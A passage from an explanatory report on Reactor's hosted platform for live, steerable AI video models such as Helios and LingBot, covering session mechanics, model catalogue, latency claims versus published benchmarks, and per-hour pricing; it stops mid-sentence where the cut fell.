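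Hardware also sat idle because the program decoded the video files during training and could not supply them fast enough for a B200 chip. The team compressed the entire dataset in advance, after which training used 57 to 58 per cent of the chip's theoretical capacity. They also found that a running average of the parameters over the course of training produced better video than the final parameters, so the average is the version to use for generation.

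People can play inside OpenDreamer, and in a browser demonstration they can switch between real *Minecraft* and the model's imitation. The release does not yet include the part that trains an agent, so anyone who wants to repeat DeepMind's diamond result still has to build the agent.

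## How does Reactor's platform run a live session?

A chunk-by-chunk model accepts new instructions while it runs, but the code that researchers publish with it usually supports one user on one machine. Reactor says laboratories write their models as scripts that a researcher runs to completion before looking at the result. To make such a model usable over the internet, Reactor sells a service that finds each user a GPU, sends video to the user and commands to the model, and clears the model's memory when the user leaves.

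### From a secret key to the first frame

A developer who joins Reactor gets an API key, a secret string that identifies the account and lets anyone who has it run up charges. The key can't go in a web page, because any visitor can read the page's code. Instead, the page requests access from the developer's server, which sends the key to Reactor, receives a token (a temporary pass) and passes the token to the page. Python programs run on a server and can use the key directly, according to Reactor's *Using the SDK*.

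A token lasts at most six hours. Developers can request a shorter life, but Reactor cuts any longer request to six hours without an error message, so a careful program reads the expiry time in the reply. In May, one token worked with every model open to the account, according to Reactor's FAQ. By November, the tokens that TanStack's programming library requests worked with only one model, according to TanStack's guide to Reactor. This restriction reduces the harm if somebody copies a token.

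With the token in hand, the page names a model and connects. The connection passes through four states, which Reactor defines as follows:

| State | What it means |
|---|---|
| Disconnected | There is no active connection |
| Connecting | The client is negotiating with Reactor to create a session |
| Waiting | The session exists but does not have a GPU yet |
| Ready | The client has a connection to the GPU and can send commands |

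The wait usually lasts a few seconds, but if every GPU that runs the chosen model is busy, it lasts until one becomes free.

The connection to the GPU uses WebRTC, the open standard behind video calls in the browser. The model's video reaches the page as a media track, as another person's camera feed would in a call. Reactor explains that commands travel to the model over a separate data channel in the same connection, so the page can send them without interrupting the video. Some models also accept a media track from the user, for example from a webcam. A Python client receives each frame as an array of numbers, which suits programs that analyse the pictures instead of showing them.

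### Steering Helios

Once the session is ready, Helios has a GPU but generates nothing until it gets a prompt and a start command. In an example from Reactor's developer reference, the program schedules "A peaceful forest at dawn" at chunk 0 and "A deer walking through the misty forest" at chunk 10, then sends the start command. Chunks are numbered from zero and have 33 frames each, so the second prompt takes over after 330 frames. At the 19.5 frames per second that the Helios researchers measured on their own hardware, that would be about 17 seconds into the video.

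The program can also set a seed, the number from which the computer generates random noise. Reusing a seed helps a developer reproduce a result while testing.

The program can schedule prompts while the video plays. If the user changes their mind about the deer, it can overwrite that prompt by scheduling a different one at chunk 10, but only until that chunk has passed, because Helios rejects prompts for past chunks. For an immediate change, a simpler command puts the new prompt into the next chunk if Helios is running, or into the current one if it is paused.

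A pause also takes effect at the end of the current chunk. Helios then keeps its place and its GPU until the program sends a command to resume. A reset clears the prompts, the scene's history and any reference image.

A reference image shows Helios what something should look like. The program can supply one before the video starts or swap it during the video, with either a sharp cut or a blend from the old image to the new. When image steering arrived in March, developers had to include the image in the command itself, and Reactor set a limit of 64 kilobytes. Since April, the SDK has been able to upload the file first and send only a reference to it. If the program changes the image and the prompt in separate commands, a chunk may begin between them and use the new image with the old prompt. To avoid this, Helios also has a command that Reactor says sets both together.

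The model also sends messages back to the application. Status messages give the current frame and chunk, the active prompt, the prompts still scheduled, and whether generation is running or paused. Separate messages report specific events. When the deer prompt takes over, for instance, Helios sends the frame number, the old prompt and the new one. An application can use this to show the user that an instruction has taken effect, instead of guessing from the elapsed time.

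Early versions of the SDK queued commands that could not be sent immediately. Reactor removed the queue in February and left each application to decide whether to drop, replace or store an unsent command. A queue suits messages that must all arrive, but a player who has tapped left, right and left again probably wants only the last tap to count.

The stream normally isn't saved, but a program can request a recording of the last few seconds, up to five minutes by default, or of the whole session so far, and download it as an MP4 file. Reactor does not keep these clips for the developer, and the download link expires after 24 hours. Fuser's *Reactor LongLive 2*, a guide to a creative tool built on the platform, describes how a user starts from a prompt, steers the shots live, stops, and saves the recording.

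### The model maker's side of the connection

Reactor's *Bring your model* explains that a conventional video script can't work live because it takes all its inputs at the beginning, returns no frames until the end, and offers no way to change a setting in between. To solve this, the model maker wraps the existing script in Reactor's runtime, a layer of Python code.

The maker first declares what the model sends out, such as one video track and one audio track, and which inputs users may change. For a simple game, these inputs might be a prompt, a brightness setting between 0 and 2, and an action with the permitted values "idle", "left", "right" and "jump". The runtime automatically turns each declared input into a command. If a user sends a brightness of 5, the runtime ignores it and keeps the old value. Reactor warns that this happens silently, so an application has to check the value itself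 to tell the user about the mistake.

The maker then writes two functions. Reactor's *Model Anatomy* explains that the runtime calls the first one once, at startup, before any user can connect. This function loads the weights into the GPU's memory, which would be far too slow to repeat for each visitor.

The second function contains the loop that makes the video. It is a Python generator, a function that produces one result, pauses, and resumes from the same place when the next result is needed. On each turn, the loop reads the current inputs, runs the model, and outputs either one frame or a batch. If it outputs a batch, such as 33 frames, the runtime releases them one by one at the intended rate.

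The runtime applies users' commands only between the generator's turns. Reactor guarantees that no input will change during a turn, even if the code reads it several times. Otherwise, a new prompt could take effect halfway through a calculation, and part of a chunk would follow the old prompt and part the new one.

When the user leaves, the runtime closes the generator, discards the inputs and empties its buffers, but leaves the weights in place. An older Reactor guide compared this to a self-driving taxi, which keeps running between passengers but should have no luggage left in it when the next one gets in. The version of the runtime in that guide required the maker to write the cleanup code. The newer version clears the declared inputs itself, along with any private values the maker stores beside them, such as the encoded form of a prompt. But the model object survives from one user to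 the next, so the maker presumably still has to erase any scene history stored directly on it. If that history isn't fully erased, one user could see traces of another's session.

Model makers can test locally with the same client code that will later connect to Reactor's cloud. To publish a model, they still have to contact the company, which calls its deployment service an "early beta". Reactor promises makers that it "never accesses or trains on your data", but according to its moderation rules, it inspects the prompts and images that users send to models.

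### What a batch queue can leave out

A service that makes finished clips can queue requests and send each to any free GPU. If the GPU fails, the service can run the job again, and the customer notices only a longer wait. The GPU doesn't have to retain anything once the file is ready. Ahres, Reactor's head of go-to-market, said in his conference talk that a batch service handles a job with a clear end, while a live service maintains a session whose context must last from one interaction to the next.

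A live session also has exclusive use of its GPU until it ends. According to Reactor's older guide for model makers, a running model can have only one active session at a time. If a hundred people each want their own world, Reactor has to keep a hundred copies of the model running, whereas a batch service could queue their requests on a dozen GPUs.

Location also matters more for live video than for a clip that takes a minute to make, because every steering command has to reach the GPU and the resulting picture has to come back. Ahres said that a user in India or Japan should get a GPU in that country, or as close as possible. Reactor says it has machines "in every major region", but doesn't list them, and that a client in Tokyo connects to a GPU in Tokyo. Serving users locally also makes capacity harder to share, since an idle machine in Virginia is little help to a player in Tokyo when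 the Japanese machines are full.

Connections also break, especially on phones, and a live user would lose the whole scene if the session ended at once. Reactor therefore keeps the session on its GPU for 30 seconds after an unexpected drop. The SDK reports the error and indicates whether recovery is possible. The application then has to wait, three seconds by default, and call the reconnect function. If it reconnects in time, the user returns to the same world. Otherwise Reactor ends the session and releases the GPU.

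A deliberate disconnection ends the session immediately by default, but a developer can request the same 30-second window. Reactor says both that a disconnected session continues to run and that it resumes "exactly where it left off". These could mean different things for a user who was walking through a street, so a developer would benefit from testing whether the scene keeps changing while the user is disconnected.

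The window protects a session from network trouble but not from a GPU failure. Reactor says the session's state is stored on the GPU that serves it, and mentions no second copy that another machine could use to continue the session.

### Session limits

In May 2026 Reactor documented these default limits:

| Limit | Default | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions at the same time | 5 | The whole account, across all its keys and models |
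| New sessions per minute | 50 | Each model on an account |
| Length of one session | 20 minutes | Each session |

Developers can ask for higher limits, and Reactor has announced no later change to the defaults.

Five sessions are enough to build and test a product, but not to open it to the public if every visitor gets a separate world. Sessions that are still connecting or waiting for a GPU count towards the five, so a few slow connections can block other users. An application in which many people watch one shared stream may need only one session for the whole audience. Ahres reported that some users were building such livestreams, with viewers voting on what happens next.

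Helios is described as an "infinite" stream, and the model has no fixed end, but Reactor ends each session at the 20-minute limit. The application then has to open a new one. The developer could reuse the prompt and supply one of the last frames as a reference image, which should give a similar-looking scene. The new session would still lack the model's record of what came before.

### From one model to a catalogue

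Reactor had one public model in March 2026, and its May documentation listed two. The choice then widened quickly:

| Model | On Reactor by | Developer | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helios | March | Peking University, ByteDance, Canva and Chengdu Anu Intelligence | Continuous video from text and images |
| LingBot | May | Robbyant, part of Ant Group | A scene that the user walks through with keys |
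| LongLive 2 | July | Nvidia | Several shots that form a continuing film |
| SANA-Streaming | July | Nvidia | Live editing of existing video |
| LTX | August | Lightricks | Talking characters with matching speech |
| Happy Oyster | August | Not named in the listings | Worlds generated as the user moves |
| Orbis | November | Visko | Steerable video with live sound |
| LingBot-World 2 | November | Robbyant | A newer explorable world |
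| Fast H3 | November | Not named in the listings | Live video |
| Matrix-Game 4.0 | November | Kunlun's Skywork AI | Game worlds guided by a conventional engine |

The dates show when a model appears in public descriptions of the service, and some models may have been available earlier. The August entries for LTX and Happy Oyster come from the AI Engineer conference's profile of Reactor. TanStack's guide lists most of the later entries, including two versions each of Orbis and Happy Oyster. The guide omits SANA-Streaming and Matrix-Game 4.0, but both may still be on the platform because it covers only models that TanStack's library supports.

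Nvidia, which made two of these models, is also an investor in Reactor. Ahres attributed LingBot to Alibaba in his talk, but the project credits the Robbyant team.

Orbis shows that the catalogue has moved beyond silent, low-resolution video. Visko launched it on 1 September with 4K output, according to gen-ai.news' *Visko launches Orbis, a new real-time AI video model* (2026). On Reactor, a program can choose 1080p, 2K or 4K, describe the sound in a separate prompt, or switch the audio off so that the GPU does not compute it. TanStack calls these resolutions delivery tiers, which leaves open whether the model generates every pixel of a 4K picture or another program enlarges a smaller one.

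Reactor says that sessions, authentication, file uploads and tracks work the same way for every model, while each model has its own commands. These commands differ more than the phrase "unified SDK and API" in the launch release might suggest. Helios can start from text alone. LingBot needs both a starting image and a prompt, and TanStack warns that if the two disagree, the image takes precedence and the world drifts. Orbis accepts an optional image but ignores a new one until the next reset, and Happy Oyster has separate commands for creating a world and starting to travel through it. A developer who switches models can keep the connection code but must rewrite and retest the controls.

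### What the application builder has to add

Reactor provides the GPUs, the video connection, the session and the tools for recovery. The builder makes the product around them, starting with the server that issues tokens. That server decides who may open a session, so it makes sense to handle user accounts and spending limits there. The builder also writes the controls, handles the 20-minute cut-off and saves any recordings worth keeping. Reactor discards the state when a session ends, so the builder also stores permanent records such as scores or a player's progress.

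Taiuti told Shao that cloud models could give robot developers more computing power without extra hardware on each robot, and that operators could upgrade the cloud computers without replacing equipment across a fleet. A lost connection is an annoyance for a film viewer, but the maker of a moving robot that depended on the cloud model would have to give it a safe way to respond until the connection returned.

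Developers are also responsible for checking simulations against rules. When an audience member at the conference asked whether Reactor tested generated simulations against fixed rules to keep their behaviour within known bounds, Ahres said it did not. He said some developers had built such checks on top of the platform and released the code, and that Reactor had reused some of the community's work. The lack of built-in checks matters most where a plausible video can mislead. In one project Ahres mentioned, trainee doctors add or remove a medicine and watch what happens to a patient. The video model will show an outcome whether or not it is medically correct, and checking it requires an expert or a separate set of medical rules.

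Reactor does part of the moderation itself. It screens prompt text and any reference images, and ends a session that breaks its policy. According to Reactor's *Content moderation*, the policy covers sexual, violent, hateful and otherwise unlawful material. That page is a summary and refers developers to the company's Acceptable Use Policy for the full rules.

Reactor says it screens what users submit, but it does not mention checks on the frames that a model generates or on live webcam video. An innocent prompt can still produce an offensive picture, so a builder who shows the output to children or a large public audience would need a separate check on the generated video.

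Builders also have good reason to screen prompts before sending them to Reactor, because the platform ends the whole session instead of rejecting only the offending prompt. Reactor says this appears in the application like any other ended session. In a livestream steered by votes, the scene could shut down for everyone watching if an offending suggestion won.

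## How quickly does the picture respond to the user?

Reactor and its investors have given figures from under 40 milliseconds to under one second for how long the picture takes to change after someone in a live session types a prompt or presses a movement key. These figures probably refer to different things. A model can deliver a new frame every 42 milliseconds and still take more than two seconds to follow an instruction.

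### The published figures

Lightspeed's May post makes its 50-millisecond claim in two ways. It applies the figure to "frame latency", which it doesn't define, and it lists two-way streaming with a delay below 50 milliseconds as a requirement for live video. The front page of Reactor's documentation makes a more modest claim, a round trip of less than one second, and the page for LingBot gives the same limit and a rate of 16 frames per second.

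Reactor's boldest claim came in an October release, which gave an end-to-end latency of less than 40 milliseconds at 60 or more frames per second, according to Nexithon Technologies. Nexithon also reports that Sapphire put the industry average above 400 milliseconds, but notes that Sapphire is an investor and the number isn't from an independent benchmark. Nexithon doesn't give the model, hardware or test method behind either figure. Shao, who interviewed Taiuti about the same funding, reported no latency figure.

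| Figure | Who gave it | What it may measure |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 ms "frame latency" | Lightspeed, May 2026 | The gap between frames, or network delay |
| Under 1 second, round trip | Reactor's documentation | The time from a command to a changed picture, for some models |
| Under 40 ms, end to end, at 60 or more frames per second | Reactor's October release, as reported by Nexithon Technologies | On its face, the time from an action to the model's response |
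| Above 400 ms, industry average | Sapphire, as reported by Nexithon Technologies | Unclear, as is the choice of companies and models |

"Frame latency" suggests frame time, the average gap between delivered frames. A frame time of 50 milliseconds corresponds to 20 frames per second. In May, Reactor's documentation listed only Helios and LingBot. LingBot runs at 16 frames per second, or one frame every 62.5 milliseconds. Helios ran at 19.5 frames per second in its developers' own tests, or one frame every 51 milliseconds. If Lightspeed meant frame time, LingBot missed the target and Helios met it only if Reactor had made the model slightly faster. If Lightspeed meant the time data spends on the network, the claim is plausible for a user near a data centre, but it leaves out the time the model takes to generate a frame.

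Reactor's figures for LingBot also match those that Robbyant, the model's maker, gave in *Advancing Open-source World Models*, so Reactor may have repeated them instead of measuring its own service.

Ahres gave another figure in his conference talk, under 100 milliseconds worldwide, but he presented it as a requirement for the experience, not a measurement of Reactor's performance.

### From the key press to the new picture

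Response time is the wait between an input and the first picture that reflects it. It has several parts, most of which do not affect the frame rate.

| Stage | What happens | What determines its length |
|---|---|---|
| Outward journey | The command travels to the GPU | Distance and network quality |
| Waiting | The GPU finishes the chunk it has already started | Anything from zero to one whole chunk |
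| Computing | The model makes the next chunk | Model size, number of steps, hardware |
| Decoding | The decoder turns compressed data into pictures | The decoder and the resolution |
| Video encoding | The server compresses the pictures for the network | The encoder and the resolution |
| Return journey | The video travels to the user | Distance and network quality |
| Buffering | The browser holds some frames back to smooth out uneven arrivals | How unsteady the connection is |
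| Display | The screen shows the frame at its next refresh | Up to 17 ms on a 60 Hz screen |

The distance between the user and the GPU sets a minimum delay. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel through 1,000 kilometres of optical fibre, so the round trip over that distance takes at least 10 milliseconds. Real connections take longer because cables do not run straight and routers add delays.

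*NVIDIA OmniDreams*, a paper on a model that simulates the view from a car's cameras, gives timings for the server's part of the work. The single-camera version has 2 billion parameters and makes eight frames at a time. On one GB300, a recent Nvidia data-centre GPU, it spends 28 milliseconds encoding the layout of the road and traffic, 84 on diffusion and 6 on decoding. That is 118 milliseconds for all eight frames, or 68 frames per second. Updating the KV cache takes another 42 milliseconds, but that runs on a separate thread, so it doesn't delay the frames.

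OmniDreams has a frame time of under 15 milliseconds, but a new instruction takes at least 118 milliseconds to affect the picture. It exceeds the 60 frames per second that Reactor reportedly claimed in October, but its computation alone takes about three times the claimed response time of 40 milliseconds.

Some features add further stages. A model with a KV cache may have to rebuild it when the prompt changes, which takes about 200 milliseconds according to *Block Cascading* (2025), a paper on speeding up chunk-based models. Reactor also lets a program enlarge Helios's output by a factor of two or four, which takes additional time. Reactor does not say how much. For a rough comparison, Nvidia's *Models*, a documentation page with benchmarks for several video models, reports that the enlarging model FlashVSR needed 373 milliseconds to produce eight frames at 1280 × 704 on a GB200 chip.

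### Why Helios can be smooth and slow

Reactor notes that a new prompt in Helios doesn't take effect until the next chunk. Each chunk has 33 frames, which last about 1.4 seconds at 24 frames per second and 2.1 seconds at 16.

Suppose Helios runs at 24 frames per second, the GPU only just keeps up with playback, and the GPU begins chunk 8 at time zero. At 0.2 seconds the user asks for snow. The GPU finishes chunk 8 with the old prompt at about 1.4 seconds, then makes chunk 9 with the new prompt, which takes until 2.75 seconds. The first snowy frame is ready about 2.5 seconds after the request. Throughout, the viewer receives a new frame every 42 milliseconds, so the video looks smooth.

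If the user had asked at 1.3 seconds, just before chunk 9 began, the wait would have been about 1.5 seconds. In general, if a chunk has n frames and the model produces r frames per second, the delay before the new frames are ready lies between n/r and 2n/r. It averages 1.5n/r if users send commands at random moments. For Helios, this gives:

| Frames per second | Frame time | Shortest delay | Average delay | Longest delay |
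|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 63 ms | 2.1 s | 3.1 s | 4.1 s |
| 19.5 | 51 ms | 1.7 s | 2.5 s | 3.4 s |
| 24 | 42 ms | 1.4 s | 2.1 s | 2.8 s |
| 60 | 17 ms | 0.6 s | 0.8 s | 1.1 s |

The table covers only waiting and computing time. Network travel, video encoding, buffering and display add more delay. The 19.5 row uses the speed that the Helios researchers measured on one H100. The other rows are illustrations, because Reactor lists a chunk size for Helios but no frame rate.

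A faster GPU would only partly reduce the delay. Even if it made each chunk instantly, a new prompt would have to wait for the current chunk to finish playing at 24 frames per second, which would take 0.7 seconds on average and up to 1.4. These figures assume that the server starts each chunk at the last possible moment. Working further ahead reduces the risk of stutters but lengthens the wait, because the user can't change frames that are already finished.

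So at ordinary frame rates, Helios can take more than a second to respond to a prompt, even though Reactor promises a round trip below one second and the code example directly beneath that promise connects to Helios. Reactor says LongLive 2, Nvidia's model for films with several shots, generates video in chunks of 29 frames, or about 1.2 seconds at 24 frames per second. By the same calculation, a new shot would be ready between 1.2 and 2.4 seconds after the command.

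The delay hardly matters for changes that the user schedules in advance. It matters when the user reacts to what is on the screen.

### What smaller chunks change

Self Forcing responds faster when it generates video in smaller chunks. On an H100, the version with twelve frames per chunk has an average delay of about 1.06 seconds before new frames are ready. The version with four frames per chunk cuts the delay to 0.67 seconds, but it produces barely half the frames that normal playback needs.

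Models built on Wan can't easily generate fewer than four pictures at a time because their autoencoder packs four into each latent frame. At 60 frames per second, four pictures last 67 milliseconds. An input would wait 33 milliseconds on average for the next group to begin, which leaves 7 of Reactor's 40 milliseconds for computation, decoding, encoding, network travel in both directions, buffering and display. If "end to end" means from the user's hand to the user's screen, the October figure requires either a model that works in smaller units or a measurement that starts just before a new group begins.

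Dreamer 4, the *Minecraft* simulator, predicts one frame at a time at more than 20 frames per second, so a new action waits for at most one frame to finish before it affects the next one. But Dreamer 4 simulates only one game, while Helios and LingBot have to generate almost anything a user describes.

More GPUs can also shorten each chunk's computing time, though with diminishing returns. With eight GB300s instead of one, single-camera OmniDreams takes 78 milliseconds per chunk instead of 118. The four-camera version speeds up much more because each camera's work can go to a different GPU. Its 16-frame chunks take 1,289 milliseconds on one GPU and 151 on sixteen.

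*Block Cascading* instead uses extra GPUs to start later chunks before the current one is complete. With five GPUs, this raised models with 14 billion parameters from 4.5 to 12.5 frames per second, and smaller models from 16 to 30. It also removed the 200-millisecond cache rebuild after a new prompt. However, overlapping chunks may weaken the effect of a late instruction, since some of the work on the next frames was already done under the old one. Response time may therefore not improve in proportion to the frame rate.

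When an audience member asked Ahres how Reactor could get its game model from 16 to 30 frames per second, he listed adding more GPUs, optimising the model's weights, and quantisation, which means storing numbers with less precision so the GPU can process them faster. He reported no results from any of these methods.

### What Nvidia measured

Nvidia has published measurements for LingBot-World, the model behind Reactor's LingBot, in its documentation for FlashDreams. Nvidia describes FlashDreams as an open-source library that developers can install on their own machines to run interactive video models. The tests compare FlashDreams with Robbyant's original code and with LightX2V, another program for running video models.

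The table below gives the time four GPUs working together take to complete one step, in which the model produces one chunk. The frame rates in brackets assume twelve frames per step.

| Software | Four H100s | Four GB200s | Four GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1,950 ms (6.2) | 1,113 ms (10.8) | 1,032 ms (11.6) |
| LightX2V | 740 ms (16.2) | 717 ms (16.7) | 602 ms (19.9) |
| FlashDreams | 629 ms (19.1) | 449 ms (26.7) | 394 ms (30.5) |

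Nvidia's benchmark pages don't give the number of frames in a LingBot-World step, so the conversion to frames per second is an estimate. A model built on Wan should produce a multiple of four frames per step after the first chunk. To keep up with 16 frames per second, a 629-millisecond step has to produce at least ten frames. The next multiple of four is twelve, which is also the number Self Forcing's main version uses. With eight frames per step, FlashDreams would reach only 12.7 frames per second on the H100s, and with sixteen it would reach 25.4. The number can also vary between installations, since the manual for SGLang, another serving program, describes LingBot's frames per chunk as a setting that controls the delay.

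Under the twelve-frame assumption, Robbyant's original code falls far short of live playback on four H100s, and LightX2V just reaches it. With FlashDreams, new frames would be ready 0.63 to 1.26 seconds after a command, or 0.94 seconds on average. The original code would take 1.95 to 3.9 seconds. "Under one second" therefore fairly describes LingBot's average response time on well-optimised software, excluding network delay, but not its response time for every command.

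Nvidia also reports that, on a single H100, FlashDreams cut the time for a step of Self Forcing's much smaller model from 432 milliseconds with the official code to 344. That makes it about 1.3 times as fast, compared with 3.1 times for LingBot-World. FlashDreams is only 1.2 times as fast as LightX2V on the H100s, so LightX2V also provides most of the improvement in LingBot-World.

Nvidia documented its method unusually well for this field. Its companion page, *Benchmarks*, explains that each result is the median of a single run, excluding the first two steps as warm-up. All the programs used the same attention software and matched settings. Nvidia published the commands for repeating the FlashDreams runs and instructions for the original code.

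But the measurements leave out much of what a user would experience, including the time to the first frame, the final cache update in each step, and everything between the server and the user's screen. They may also exclude decoding, because *LingBot-World*, Nvidia's documentation page for the model, describes its chart as covering only the diffusion network. The benchmark did not measure picture quality.

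The same page shows that Nvidia's interactive server is configured differently from the benchmarked version. The benchmarked version keeps the full cache and uses the standard Wan decoder, while the interactive server keeps only a recent window plus a few early frames and uses a lighter decoder. The interactive server is probably faster, but the published tables have no figure for it.

Nvidia's numbers are also slightly inconsistent. The OmniDreams paper reports a 2.49-fold speed-up for LingBot-World on four H100s, while the documentation reports 3.1-fold on H100s and 2.48-fold on GB200s. The paper may have named the wrong chip or described an earlier version of the software.

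Nvidia sells the chips, wrote FlashDreams and has invested in Reactor, so it is not a neutral tester. The published commands reduce that concern because anyone with four suitable GPUs can check the results. But the results are for Nvidia's software, and Reactor has not said which chips or optimisations its own LingBot service uses.

### How much delay can players and robots tolerate?

*Latency and Player Actions in Online Games* (2006), a review by Mark Claypool and Kajal Claypool, puts the tolerable delay at about 100 milliseconds for first-person games, 500 milliseconds for third-person games, and one second for games in which the player directs an army or city from above. These limits concern network delay. A conventional game can hide some of that delay by moving the player's character on the local machine before the server replies, but a player in a cloud-generated world has to wait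 for the server to send the picture.

LingBot's estimated delay of 0.63 to 1.26 seconds is several times the limit for a first-person game, so walking through its worlds is more like exploring than playing an action game. Helios's delay of 1.7 to 3.4 seconds is too long even for the types of game where delay matters least. It could still suit a story in which the user asks for a dragon and watches it arrive, or a livestream where voting takes much longer than generating the video.

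Reactor warns developers that a player who taps a key and releases it before the next chunk begins may see no movement, because LingBot reads its movement controls only at the start of a chunk. Once the program sends "forward", the camera keeps moving until the program sends "idle" or another direction.

Turning has the opposite problem. By default, the camera turns 5 degrees for each latent frame, which is 20 degrees a second at four pictures per latent frame and 16 pictures per second. If a command takes one second to show, a player who releases the key when a door appears in the centre of the screen will end up facing about 20 degrees past it. A developer can set a slower rotation to reduce the overshoot, but this makes turning around more tedious.

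Robots vary much more in how much delay they can tolerate. Nexithon Technologies writes that low-level control cycles, in which a robot adjusts its motors, last from a few milliseconds to a few tens of milliseconds, though it cites no source for that range. It concludes that a hosted model with a 40-millisecond delay can't be part of such a loop. A robot using one would therefore need to run fast control on board and use the hosted model only for slower decisions.

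Testing robot software inside a generated world is easier because the simulator can stop its clock until the next frames arrive. A slow model makes the test take longer but doesn't delay the robot in simulated time. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* describes this setup with AlpaSim, an open-source driving simulator. AlpaSim sends the video model the planned paths of the test car and surrounding traffic, and advances its clock only after it receives the pictures.

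Generating video in chunks can delay the driving software's reactions even when the simulation clock is stopped. AlpaSim has to supply every position for the whole chunk before the model draws it, so the software can't change course partway through in response to something it sees. An eight-frame chunk covers 267 milliseconds at 30 frames per second, while one driving system in the paper makes a new plan every 100 milliseconds. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers 3.7 metres during the chunk and 1.4 metres between plans. If a child steps into the road early in the chunk, the simulated car may react later than the same software would in a real car.

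The OmniDreams team considered two ways around this. One lets the driving software keep planning during a chunk using only old pictures, which some research systems can't do. The team chose the other, which gets a longer path from the software at the start of each chunk and follows it until the next. Neither gives the software new pictures mid-chunk. In the long term, the team aims to generate one frame at a time.

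### Has Reactor published a benchmark?

Reactor does not appear to have published a speed benchmark that an outsider could repeat. Nexithon Technologies reports that Reactor has promised serving results on named Nvidia hardware by 31 December 2026. As of 5 December, it did not appear to have released them.

Reactor's SDK gives developers the network round-trip time, the received frame rate and the variation in arrival times every two seconds, but not the time from a command to a changed picture. A program can time the message that Helios sends when it switches prompts, but the first new frame may not appear on the screen at that moment. A more reliable test would be to film the keyboard and screen together, send a command that unmistakably changes the scene, and count the camera's frames between the key press and the change. The tester would have to repeat this many times, because the result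 depends on how far the model has got with its current chunk.

The promised results could answer the main questions if they specify the model, chunk size, resolution, number of GPUs and distance to the user, and include slow responses as well as the average. Step times on a named chip would let customers compare Reactor's engine with FlashDreams, but checking the 40-millisecond claim requires a measurement at the user's end of the connection.

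## What does an hour of live video cost?

An hour of Helios costs $6.12 at the rate in Reactor's documentation from May 2026. That pays for one stream, so the total rises with each person who steers a separate video.

### What Reactor bills for

Reactor charges for the time a session holds a GPU. Billing starts when the session is ready and continues until it ends, even if the user isn't steering or watching the video. Connecting and waiting for an available GPU cost nothing. Reactor has no subscription, minimum spend or fee per team member, and gives new accounts some free credits.

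If the connection drops, Reactor keeps charging for the 30 seconds in which the user can reconnect. It does the same if the developer disconnects with the recovery option switched on. Disconnecting without that option releases the GPU and ends the charges immediately.

Customers buy credits in advance, at 10,000 to the dollar. Purchased credits expire after 365 days and free ones after 90. A sample reply from Reactor's price service lists Helios at 17 credits a second, which gives these prices:

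| Time on the GPU | Price of Helios |
|---|---|
| 1 second | $0.0017 |
| 1 minute | $0.10 |
| 20 minutes, the default session limit | $2.04 |
| 1 hour | $6.12 |

Suppose a user waits eight seconds for a GPU, steers Helios for six minutes, then leaves the page open for another nine. The phone then loses its connection and never reconnects. Reactor bills for fifteen and a half minutes, or $1.58, of which the six minutes of steering account for 61 cents.

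Reactor therefore advises developers to disconnect idle users and to set a time limit, such as five minutes for a demonstration. It also sees no benefit in opening a session before the user is ready to interact, but opening a Helios session ten seconds early costs under two cents and could spare the user most of the wait for a GPU.

In May, developers could check their spending only on Reactor's website, because the tools for reading it from a program were still in development. Developers who wanted to charge users for their time, or cut them off when they reached a spending limit, had to count the seconds themselves.

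The 17-credit rate comes from a code example, so it may have been an illustration. Reactor also warned that prices could change during the beta. Developers can get current rates from the price service without an account. Multiplying a rate in credits per second by 0.36 gives the price in dollars per hour.

### Why every viewer costs more money

A studio makes a film once and then copies it very cheaply. Similarly, a developer could record 90 minutes of Helios, spread over five sessions, for $9.18 and show the recording to a million people. If each person steered a private version instead, it would cost $9.18 million in total.

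An ordinary video game responds to each player, but the player's own console or computer draws the pictures. The player pays for that machine and its electricity, so an extra hour of play costs the publisher almost nothing. With a hosted live model, the publisher's costs rise with every hour played.

At the May rate, a $15 monthly subscription would cover about two and a half hours of Helios a month. A single $60 purchase would cover just under ten hours. If advertisers paid two cents per ad, the developer would have to show each user 306 ads an hour to cover the cost of the video. These prices are examples, and this much use would leave nothing for app-store fees, staff or the rest of the product.

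But live video is cheap to produce compared with finished clips. *Pricing built to scale from weekend project*, from the AI model host Oxen.ai, lists the batch model Seedance 2.5 at $0.26 per second of 720p video, about 153 times the Helios rate. The two models differ in picture quality and resolution, so this isn't a like-for-like comparison. At these prices, a Seedance clip watched by more than about 153 people costs less per viewer than giving each of them a private Helios session of the same length.

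### The bill for 1,000 users

If 1,000 people each run a separate Helios session at once, the bill is $6,120 an hour. Two hours at that level every evening would come to about $367,000 over a 30-day month.

Reactor did not design its standard accounts for 1,000 simultaneous sessions. The default limit is five, which caps spending on Helios at $30.60 an hour and limits the damage from a stolen key. The billing page sets a maximum balance of $10,000, enough to run 1,000 sessions for 98 minutes, although the sample reply on the same page shows no cap. A customer running that many would need a separate agreement with Reactor and would probably negotiate the price.

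The alternative is to rent the GPUs directly. In February 2026 Oxen.ai charged $4.87 an hour for one H100 running the 14-billion-parameter Wan 2.1, the model Helios is based on, according to an earlier version of its price list, also titled *Pricing built to scale from weekend project*. Helios reached 19.5 frames per second on one H100 in its developers' tests, so one chip per user is a reasonable assumption. A thousand H100s would cost $4,870 an hour, about a fifth less than Reactor.

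But the developer also pays for rented GPUs when nobody is using them. Renting 1,000 all day would cost $116,880, compared with $12,240 for two hours on Reactor. At these prices, renting saves money only if each GPU is busy for more than about 19 hours a day, not counting the cost of building the streaming and session software.

Reactor takes on this risk for its customers. If it paid Oxen.ai's price for its GPUs, it would have to bill each one 80 per cent of the time to cover the rent. At $3 an hour, 49 per cent would be enough. Reactor hasn't disclosed what it pays, but a large AWS customer probably pays less than retail. Even so, demand rises and falls during the day, and idle machines in one region can't easily serve users in another.

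Other models could cost much more than Helios. Nvidia used four H100s for its LingBot-World tests, and renting four at Oxen.ai's price would cost $19.48 an hour. To recover that, Reactor would have to charge about 54 credits a second, more than three times the Helios rate. Reactor may use different chips or fewer of them, but the difference in cost helps explain why it sets a separate price for each model.

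### Sharing a stream

If many people watch the same video, Reactor generates it once and the developer pays another service to distribute it. For ordinary live video, *Live Stream API pricing* lists Google Cloud's charges as $0.14 an hour to receive a high-definition stream and $0.45 an hour to encode it for viewers in the common H.264 format. The total of $0.59 an hour is about a tenth of the price of Helios and doesn't change with the size of the audience.

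Delivery does grow with the audience. Cloudflare's *Pricing* lists live video at $0.002 a minute for each participant, or $0.12 an hour, in a service built for video calls. For 1,000 users, combining that price with the Helios rate gives:

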